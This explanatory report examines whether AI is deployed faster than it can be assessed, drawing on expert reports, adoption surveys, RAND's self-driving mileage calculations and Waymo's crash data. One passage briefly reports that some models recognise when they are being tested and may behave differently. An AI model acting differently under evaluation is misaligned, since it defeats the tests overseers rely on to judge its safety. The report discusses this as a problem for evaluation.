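# AI in cars, schools, financial markets and war at once: how fast it is being deployed and how anyone can know it is safe

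## The argument that AI is being deployed faster than it can be assessed

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that learn from data how to produce predictions, text, images, decisions or actions. Banks and hospitals have used simple kinds for decades. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, AI has spread to far more people and kinds of work, including driving, teaching, share trading and war. Many researchers and officials argue that this is happening too fast for anyone to find out whether the systems are safe. Others answer that adoption in dangerous work is slower than it looks, and that delay also harms the people whom a better system would have protected.

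The argument is that AI systems keep going into *wide release* before *pre-release evaluation* is good enough. Wide release means making a system available to the general public, or to a whole organisation or armed force, beyond a limited trial. Pre-release evaluation is any test, trial or analysis done before that point to judge how the system will behave.

### Four premises

"Too fast" usually runs several claims together, and each could be true without the others:

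1. People and organisations take up AI quickly.
2. Nobody can measure the risks of a new use well before wide release.
3. Once harm has appeared, or people have come to depend on the system, withdrawing it is hard.
4. Many sectors are going through this at the same time.

The argument depends more on the claim about withdrawal than is usually recognized. If a company could cheaply withdraw a system on the day a problem appeared, before anyone had suffered much, quick release would be a good way to learn. The claim about many sectors makes the concern more serious, because regulators, courts and insurers who could cope with one surprise may have to cope with several.

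Two expert reports come closest to making the whole argument. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park in England and drew on more than 100 experts. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the work of forty scientists on a panel that the General Assembly created in 2025. The two reports are not fully independent, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the panel behind the second. The panel also cites the earlier report for its central idea, the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may impose useless or harmful rules, while one that waits for proof may act too late. Neither report recommends policies, including a slowdown.

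The United Nations panel compares the spread of AI with that of earlier technologies. Electricity took decades to reach most households, and the World Wide Web took about 15 years to reach a billion users. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and over a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Bengio and colleagues add that the spread is uneven, with more than half the population using AI in some countries and probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. However, signing up for a free website is easy, and the number of users doesn't measure how much depends on what they do there.

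According to the panel, companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that the companies choose to share. Medicines and aircraft, by contrast, are assessed independently. It adds that models can memorise the answers to published tests, and that the best models score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, which then can't show which of those models is more capable. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and may behave differently as a result. Agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools with little supervision, are even harder to test because several of them may interact in ways that testing a single agent would not reveal.

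Bengio and colleagues also point out that test performance does not reliably predict risk in real use. They report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out, from their own testing, that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers released the models anyway, with extra safeguards.

General-purpose systems are also difficult to assess because their users decide what to use them for. According to the United Nations panel, about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. A clinic that tests a model for typing up notes learns little about how it performs when someone at home asks it for a diagnosis.

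There is less evidence that deployed AI is hard to withdraw. The clearest case is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone can then download and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace a version overnight. Dependence on AI is a separate obstacle to withdrawal. The panel warns that most countries rely on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. Bengio and colleagues cite early signs that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, which would make it harder to go back to the old way of working.

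Hardly anyone disputes that many sectors are adopting AI at once, but the consequences are less clear. If many sectors run the same few models, one fault could appear in all of them. A simpler concern is that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow the changes and adapt their rules, according to the United Nations panel.

Both reports deal mainly with general-purpose systems, and the panel's mandate excludes military uses. A program that reads mammograms does only one task, and the panel describes task-specific tools as easier to assess in some settings. Applying the claim about measurement to such a tool therefore requires a separate argument.

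### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in England, made a general form of this argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is cheap to change, but nobody knows which changes it needs, because its effects depend on wide use that has not happened yet. By the time wide use reveals those effects, factories, habits, laws and livelihoods have developed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

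Cars are a fair example. A city council could easily have kept them out in 1905 but had little reason to. By 1965, crashes and smog had given it plenty of reasons, but the suburbs were full of people who had no other way to get to work.

The strong form of the precautionary principle blocks a new technology until its developers show that it will do no harm. Very little could pass that test. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 international statement on the environment, has a milder form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective protection where damage may be serious or irreversible. Collingridge instead recommended trial and error in which mistakes do little damage, with flexible designs, small steps, many decision-makers rather than one, and quick learning from each step.

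Trouble comes when people grow dependent on a system before evidence of any harm has built up. Fast adoption speeds up both processes. If a fault affects one user in a million, about a hundred people will encounter it among 100 million users, and anyone monitoring the system for problems can find it quickly. A careful trial with 500 people has roughly a 1-in-2,000 chance of showing the fault even once. Fast adoption hinders assessment most where nobody collects the data, or where the harm takes years to appear, as a slow loss of skill among pupils would.

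### What the adoption figures count

Official figures for AI adoption differ by a factor of ten, mostly because they measure different things. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American businesses were using AI in early May 2026. It counts a business as a user if it used AI in at least one business function during the previous two weeks.

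The measured share of firms using AI depends heavily on how the Census Bureau words its question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI "in producing goods or services". Among firms with 250 or more employees, about 12% said yes in September 2025 under the old wording and about 30% in February 2026 under the new one, according to charts by the programmer Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The share had reached about 41% by October 2026. The question stayed the same over those eight months, so the rise of roughly ten points is real growth. On 19 October the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI, to comply with an executive order, which may again make the results hard to compare with earlier ones.

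*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three American surveys from late 2025. One found that 18% of firms had adopted AI, another that 41% of workers used it, and the third that 78% of workers had an employer that had adopted it, whether or not they used it themselves. All three figures can be right because they measure different things. Weighting by employees gives a much higher figure than counting firms because large firms adopt the most, and firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers.

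*Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, a European Central Bank paper by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, reported in December 2025 that about 70% of firms surveyed used AI to some degree, but only 7% described their use as significant.

| Share | Of whom | What counts as a yes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.8% | US businesses, May 2026 | Any use in any business function in the past two weeks | U.S. Census Bureau |
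| 41% | US workers, November 2025 | Any use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for work | Allen |
| 12% | US workers, November 2025 | Daily use of generative AI for work in the past week | Allen |
| 78% | US workers, November 2025 | Employer has adopted AI in some form | Allen |
| 70% | Euro area firms, December 2025 | Any use, including experiments | Ferrando and colleagues |
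| 7% | Euro area firms, December 2025 | Use that the firm itself calls significant | Ferrando and colleagues |

Other work also suggests that AI use is wide but shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over three years.

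None of these surveys separates dangerous uses of AI from harmless ones. A hospital that drafts appointment letters with a chatbot would give the same answer as one that lets software decide which patient a nurse sees first. The figures show that many organisations have tried AI, but they provide almost no evidence of whether those organisations rely on it where mistakes can injure people.

### The reply: AI as a normal technology

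That gap is where the main reply begins. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but did so over decades. (Both also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two camps overlap.)

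They divide progress into four stages. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Innovation* turns methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider social process by which use spreads, often with changes to workplaces, habits and laws. Invention may be very fast, but benefits and harms arise mostly from use, and each later stage has its own limits on speed.

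Narayanan and Kapoor argue that those limits are severe in safety-critical work. They had earlier collected about 50 applications in which organisations predict how individuals will behave and use the predictions to make decisions about them, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most used decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked variables, and none used the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. They argue that safety is a major reason, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee in testing everything it will meet in use. Regulators then enforce this caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because developers could expand the cars' road experience only as far as safety allowed at each stage.

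Elsewhere the limit is the time people need to reorganise their work. A survey from August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use came to 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The essay also cites the electrification of factories, which brought large productivity gains only after nearly 40 years, once owners had redesigned the buildings around production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the claim that risks are hard to measure beforehand, and they list chatbot failures that developers missed before release but that look obvious in hindsight. But they conclude that institutions hold back because they know they cannot measure the risks. The disagreement is about whether institutions do hold back.

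AI may not always be assessed before it is deployed. A regulator can block a medical device before it is sold because the maker has to apply for approval, but an employee can bring a general chatbot into a workplace on a phone. Using Census data from late 2025 and early 2026, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not adopted it. Some organisations, such as militaries, also do not answer to an outside regulator and can change their own rules.

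The essay's reasoning from history can also be challenged. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens objects that the essay moves from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies" and then to "AI is normal", although gradual impact alone proves neither of the other two claims. The objection has some force on the narrower question of pace. The slow adoption of complex models by hospitals and courts is good evidence of how those institutions behaved under the pressures of the time, but competitive pressure has grown since. Some of the essay's numbers are also out of date. Its estimate of working hours, for example, predates most of the growth shown in the surveys above.

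### Terms for judging a record

Testing either side against real cases requires some care about what a safety record means. Three terms describe the record itself.

*Exposure* is the amount of use over which someone counts failures, such as miles driven, patients screened or conversations held. Two accidents in a year is a worse record for someone who drives only on Sundays than for a courier who drives all day. The *comparator* is whatever the record is measured against. To find out whether a new bus route is punctual, a passenger would compare it with the old route on the same streets at the same hours, not with a night bus on empty roads. The *operating domain* is the set of conditions that a system is built and approved for. A moped is legal in town but illegal on a motorway, and a good record in town doesn't justify riding it on a motorway.

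The other three are ways of controlling a release. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Before a fairground ride opens, for example, the operator might have to show what load the restraints hold, who inspected them and what happens in a power cut. In a *staged release*, the developer gives a system to increasingly large groups and checks the results before each expansion, much as a new restaurant cooks for friends, then for a half-full room, before opening to everyone. *Post-release monitoring* means collecting and checking data on a system's behaviour and harms once it is in use. Drug regulators do this when they log the side effects that patients report after a medicine goes on sale.

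### What would count as evidence

Either side of the argument can explain away a single news story. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor find it strange that interest in their thesis surged after GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, disappointed many people. They ask how reliable someone's evidence was if one product could change their view of where AI is heading. The same caution applies to a single crash or scandal.

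A case supports the argument about pace if an organisation widely released a system in a setting where errors injure or ruin people, serious harm followed that pre-release evaluation had missed, and the organisation withdrew the system slowly or incompletely. Why the evaluation missed the harm also matters. If a cheap, well-known test would have found it, the organisation acted too hastily, and the remedy is to run the test. If no available test could have found it, the case supports the stronger claim that the risk could not be measured in advance.

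The reply gains support from long trials, from operating domains that widen only after good results, from gatekeepers who refuse approval, and from systems that beat a fair comparator. Slow deployment supports it only if safety is the reason for the slowness. When Ferrando and colleagues asked euro area firms what held them back, the most common answer was a lack of AI skills, followed by concerns about data, privacy and ethics and by incompatible software. A firm that is slow because it lacks trained staff will speed up once it has hired them, whether or not anyone has established that the AI is safe.

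Both sides can cite suspensions and recalls, one as proof that the safeguards work and the other as proof that the release came too early. A halt is evidence of working safeguards if the operator's own monitoring triggered it before anyone was badly hurt, and evidence of a premature release if it came after injuries, on information from journalists or the police.

Known cases are also a skewed sample. The published record probably understates caution, because news coverage goes to failures rather than to hospitals that decide not to buy a product. It may also understate harm, because organisations that don't count their failures can't report them.

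## How many miles prove a car safe: the RAND calculation and the case against waiting

Governments count road deaths and know roughly how far people drive, so the death rate per mile of self-driving cars can be compared with that of human drivers. In 2013 the United States recorded 32,719 road deaths, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the end of 2015 Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles without a death. Average human drivers would have caused only about 0.014 deaths over the same distance, so Google's record was little evidence that its cars were safer. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough.

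### The rule of three

Suppose fatal failures occur independently, at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a fatal failure is 1 − r, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n. When r is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718.

A tester who has seen n clean miles wants to rule out failure rates that are too high. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which means rejecting any rate that would have given such a clean run less than a 5% chance. The borderline rate is the one for which

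e^(−rn) = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives rn = −ln 0.05, which is about 3, so r is about 3/n. This result is called the *rule of three*. After n units of use with no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate of such reactions is probably below 1 in 100.

Rearranging the formula gives the distance a car needs, n = 3/r. If r is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the car must drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

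The 95% means that a car worse than the limit would have had at least a 95% chance of failing the test, not that the car has a 95% probability of being safe. ISO 21448, an international safety standard for automated driving, uses the same formula as a stopping rule, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). If a hazardous event happens before the test ends, the developer cannot simply keep driving until the numbers improve, because that would let cars worse than the limit pass more often than the stated 5%.

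### Why a close comparison takes billions of miles

Driving 275 million miles without a death only sets an upper limit on the death rate, and self-driving cars that cover that distance will probably have some deaths. Measuring their actual death rate takes much longer, because random counts fluctuate by roughly their square root. With x deaths on record, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so getting it down to 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

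Showing that a car is safer than human drivers is harder still when the difference is small. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and a car that is truly 20% safer would cause about 43. Chance alone typically moves the car's count by six or seven in either direction, so a gap of 11 is barely enough to pass a test at 95% confidence, and the car would pass about half the time. Raising its chance of passing (the *power* of the test) to 80% takes 11 billion miles. For a car that is only 5% safer, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles.

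Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they need far fewer miles:

| What the test would show with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
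| The car beats human drivers, if it is truly 20% better (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

It is therefore feasible to establish a good crash record, but using it to predict deaths means assuming that a car that avoids minor collisions avoids fatal ones about as well. That may not hold, because computers may fail differently from people. Fleets have also grown. By Waymo's count, its robotaxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, though mostly in public service rather than in tests before release.

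The human death rate used as the benchmark also changes over time. Americans had 1.73 road deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate at about 1.34 in 2022. Using the 2022 rate cuts the required 275 million miles to about 224 million, although the self-driving car is no safer than before. A stricter benchmark, such as the death rate for sober drivers, raises the requirement. Drunk driving was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes when Kalra and Paddock wrote, so a car that only matches the average driver is probably less safe than a sober driver.

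### An older problem with software

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, trace the difficulty to work on software in the early 1990s. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, a co-author of the 2020 paper, argued that some systems must be so reliable that no practical amount of failure-free testing could confirm their reliability.

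The same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA did the calculation for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours on average. A tester running a single copy could expect to wait over a million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years.

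Butler and Finelli also examined the shortcut of fixing each bug as it turns up, plotting how fast the failure rate falls, and extrapolating. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

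Faster testing helps only where the software receives inputs rarely. If the software handled one input a day, and a tester could run each one in a tenth of a second, the expected wait would fall to about 16 months. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, and a self-driving car is much closer to that rate than to one a day.

Butler and Finelli used the word "ultrareliability" for less than one failure in 10 million hours. At 25 miles per hour, human drivers average one death in about 3.7 million hours, so a car as safe as a person falls just short of that range, and one ten times safer is well inside it.

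### What an update or a new city does to the count

The rule of three holds only if the car does not change and the test roads resemble the roads where people will use it. Developers routinely violate both conditions.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, aims for a death rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers. It estimates that proving this rate would take 30 billion miles of driving. That is only enough driving for one expected failure, and the rule of three gives about 90 billion. The paper also argues that if a developer then changes one line of the planning software, testing has to start again, because the change may have introduced a new fault. Mobileye had an interest in this conclusion, because the paper offers the company's own mathematical rules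 for safe driving as the alternative. But the need to retest changed software is widely accepted. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires that tests behind a reliability claim use the same version of the software.

Moving to a new city changes a car's operating domain, the conditions it drives in, even if the car itself stays the same. A clean record on wide, dry streets is weak evidence of safety on icy hills. A developer can also accumulate miles on empty roads where almost nothing could go wrong.

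Starting again after every change is too strict, though. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the habit of either keeping all the old evidence or discarding all of it. For example, a new font on the passenger screen hardly affects the evidence about the brakes from 100 million miles of driving. But someone has to argue that a change is harmless, and the safety claim then depends on how good that argument is.

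### What can supplement driving

By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles of driving and driven about 20 million on real roads. Simulated miles are evidence of safety only if the simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians react to the car as real ones would. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain why checking the simulator once is not enough. It might predict the accident rate of one version of the car perfectly, but a new version might make a very rare manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulator's designers didn't model that confusion, the new version will look as safe as the old one.

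Testers can also stage hazards on a closed track, such as a child running out between parked cars. They have to assume that the hazards they chose include the dangers that matter, and that a car that passes will cope with similar situations they didn't test. Neither assumption is reliable if the developer has tuned the car to the test.

Prior evidence can reduce the number of test miles needed. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a degree of belief, based perhaps on design reviews and simulation, and updates it as results arrive. But hardly anyone can honestly assign a probability to every possible failure rate, so Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for only a partial statement of belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Their method, called conservative Bayesian inference, then uses the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this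 statement.

If no one has died, the least favourable case is that the car either only just meets the goal or is only just worse than the average human driver. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a death improves the odds slightly, because a worse car would have been more likely to kill someone by then. The odds reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles.

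To support a rate of about 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, the assessor who began with 90% confidence needs about 190 million miles if there have been no deaths, but 3.9 billion if there has been one. The assessor also needs grounds for the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple backup systems that bring the car to a safe stop, which engineers can check by conventional methods. If the 90% is only optimism, the 69 million figure is unjustified too.

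The method can also apply existing evidence to a new city or software version. After 69 million clean miles in one city, an assessor who is certain that the next city is no more dangerous needs no further miles there. An assessor who is 99% confident needs about 19 million more, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor's strong belief in the car's safety applied only to the first city. In an example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with 90% confidence that summer is no worse. A thousand failure-free traffic scenarios from the winter then replace only about 120 in the summer.

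Poor records can make such calculations unreliable. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), if a log records only that something went wrong, without separating a missed danger from needless braking, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

A safety case relies instead on a structured argument, which *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) compares with the way engineers show that a skyscraper will stand. They argue from its structure and the forces it will face, since testing would reveal little. For a car, the argument has to connect the software's specification, the behaviour of its sensors and brakes, and assumptions about how people act, and justify each link. The hardest link is perception. Developers use machine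 learning to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so engineers have no complete specification to check the software against.

Limited public use can supply evidence about safety. Salako and Muhammad describe a form of staged release in which safe driving by a small fleet supports a cautious prediction about the next period. But this puts the public at some risk before anyone has proved the car safe. Whether that risk is acceptable depends partly on how much harm waiting would cause.

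### "The Enemy of Good" and the cost of waiting

If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road leads to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 paper by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, compared allowing self-driving cars onto the market when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a calculator rather than a forecast. The user supplies assumptions about how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, how fast self-driving cars will spread and improve, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model then estimates yearly deaths with and without self-driving cars.

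Kalra and Groves ran 500 such futures. Releasing the cars early saved more lives over the long term in all of them, and in nearly all conditions over the short term as well, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures in detail:

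| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they do 80% of US driving | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president and co-founder of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the research.

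Most of the 1.1 million lives are saved later, by cars that are far safer than human drivers. The initial 10% improvement contributes very little. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so even if cars that were 10% safer had done all the driving, they would have saved only about 3,700 lives that year. Early release saves more lives mainly because it makes the much safer cars common sooner.

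That depends on public use making the cars better. RAND argues that driving software learns from varied experience, which small test fleets gather slowly. This is plausible, but the model's results cannot confirm it, because the user chooses how fast the cars improve. If simulation and a modest fleet could improve the cars almost as quickly, nearly perfect cars would be ready well before 2040, and waiting for them would cause far fewer extra deaths. Kalra and Groves considered rapid improvement without widespread use and thought it implausible. Learning also makes safety harder to prove, because developers deliver the improvements through software updates, and each update weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

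The argument also assumes that the first cars are better than human drivers. The formula in *Driving to Safety* implies that showing a 10% improvement with 80% power would take about 51 billion miles. A regulator could adopt the 10% threshold but could not use road tests to check whether a car had met it. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quoted Kalra as saying that no one yet knew how to demonstrate the required level of safety.

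The harm from releasing unsafe cars depends on how many are on the road. Suppose the first self-driving cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers and did 1% of American driving, about 30 billion miles a year. They would cause about 33 extra deaths a year, and careful counting could establish the excess in roughly two years. If they did half of all driving, they would cause over 1,600 extra deaths a year. In principle a few weeks of data could reveal the excess, but by then half the country's driving would depend on the cars. The case for releasing imperfect cars is therefore much stronger when the early fleet is small and somebody is monitoring its safety record.

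Neither calculation accounts well for failures that affect many cars at once. The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, and Transport Topics points out that the RAND model leaves out hacking. A hacker who took control of a whole fleet could quickly cause as many deaths as the cars had prevented over several years.

Public anger could also take the cars off the road. In an article republished by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, Groves warned that if people were not ready for deaths involving self-driving cars, the technology might go "on ice for 20 years". If that happened soon after a 2020 launch, the cars would return at about the date of the late release, and most of the advantage of starting early would be lost. That could be worse than waiting if the cars had not improved during the freeze. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than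 average and nearly perfect.

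## Robotaxis: a strong crash record and a freeway ban

A robotaxi is a taxi that operates with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, leads the American market and publishes both its mileage and its crashes, so its cars are the best available test of the calculations above. They have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same city streets. California nevertheless banned them from its freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

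### Expansion city by city

Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, and UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* puts the number of markets at 15. In August 2026 California let the company expand across the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week, about five times the area of San Francisco (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo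 adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Until November 2025, Waymo carried passengers only on surface streets, which are ordinary roads with junctions and traffic lights. It then started freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, initially for early-access users, according to Jacobs in *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix*. Waymo added freeway rides in Miami in May 2026 and in Austin in September.

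### What Waymo requires before a release

Waymo reviews whether its cars are ready before a major change, such as a safety-relevant software update, a new area or a new vehicle model. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the process, and *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Waymo employees Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), lists the twelve criteria.

Several criteria concern the engineers' own work, such as whether they have finished analysing hazards and have dealt with every bug in scope. Others predict how the cars will behave. In one set of tests, another road user does something dangerous, and the software has to avoid the collision about as well as a model of a sober driver who is watching the road, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. Analysts also use real and simulated crashes and near misses to predict a crash rate per million miles at each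 level of severity, and they compare it with a human rate. Further criteria cover traffic rules, cars that stop and block the road, and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. The last criterion requires monitoring after release, with the option of suspending the service.

A specialist reports on each method to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to the company's Safety Board. Besides approving or refusing, the board can exclude conditions such as dense fog, send the software to a few cars at a time, cap the total mileage, and allow fewer miles in a city whose weather the cars have driven in less.

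Waymo combines a safety case with a staged release, and its review considers much more than the number of miles driven. But outsiders cannot check the result, because Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, and both the people who review the safety case and those who make the decision work for Waymo.

### How Waymo builds the human comparator

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company's public safety data. Waymo reports that, compared with human drivers over the same distance, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

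To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates from the counties where its cars drive. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

It then weights the human crash rate by location, because robotaxis spend much of their time in dense districts, where people crash more often. Suppose human drivers have 5 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs. If robotaxis do 80% of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1, or 4.2 crashes per million miles. If people drive mostly in the suburbs, their overall average would be much lower, and using it as the benchmark would make robotaxis look worse than they are. The human benchmark also varies widely by city. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

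The comparison must also account for unreported crashes. Robotaxi companies have to report every crash with an alleged injury to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, but NHTSA estimates that human drivers leave about 32% of injury crashes unreported. Dividing the number of crashes in police records by 0.68 corrects for this and raises the human rate by 47%. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would shrink to about 74%. Waymo does not correct for unreported serious-injury crashes, so any that exist make human drivers look safer than they are.

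Waymo compares robotaxis with human drivers by counting the vehicles involved in crashes per mile. Counting crashes per mile instead is a less obvious mistake. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in a crash after 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has done no worse, although its crashes per mile are twice as high.

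Waymo cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, because the mileage data are yearly averages. It also compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk ones, because nobody has good figures for how far sober people drive. Insurance claims allow a partial check against a stricter benchmark: recent human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment than the average car. In work with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re examined 25.3 million driverless miles and found 90% fewer injury claims than for those newer cars (Jang 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*). The 90% figure is based on only two injury claims.

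### Fifty-eight expected crashes and three observed

The 95% figure also comes from very few crashes. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is a reduction of about 95%, human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo's cars had 3. The city figures imply that two of these were in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

Chance alone could easily have made the count one or six crashes instead of three. For rare, independent events, the exact 95% interval around a count of 3 runs from 0.62 to 8.77. A fleet with a long-run average of 8.77 crashes would have only a 2.5% chance of three or fewer, and a fleet with an average of 0.62 would have a 2.5% chance of three or more. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times it.

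The conclusion holds because even the top of the interval, 8.77, is far below 58. Compared with 58, the interval represents a reduction of 85% to 99%. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of three or fewer such crashes would be less than one in a billion billion.

Errors in the human crash rate used for comparison matter more here than chance. The difference would disappear at this level of confidence only if Waymo had overstated that rate more than sixfold. Waymo may also have undercounted its own serious crashes, because it includes one only if it has obtained a police report that confirms the injury. But with nine serious crashes instead of three, the reduction would still be at least 70%.

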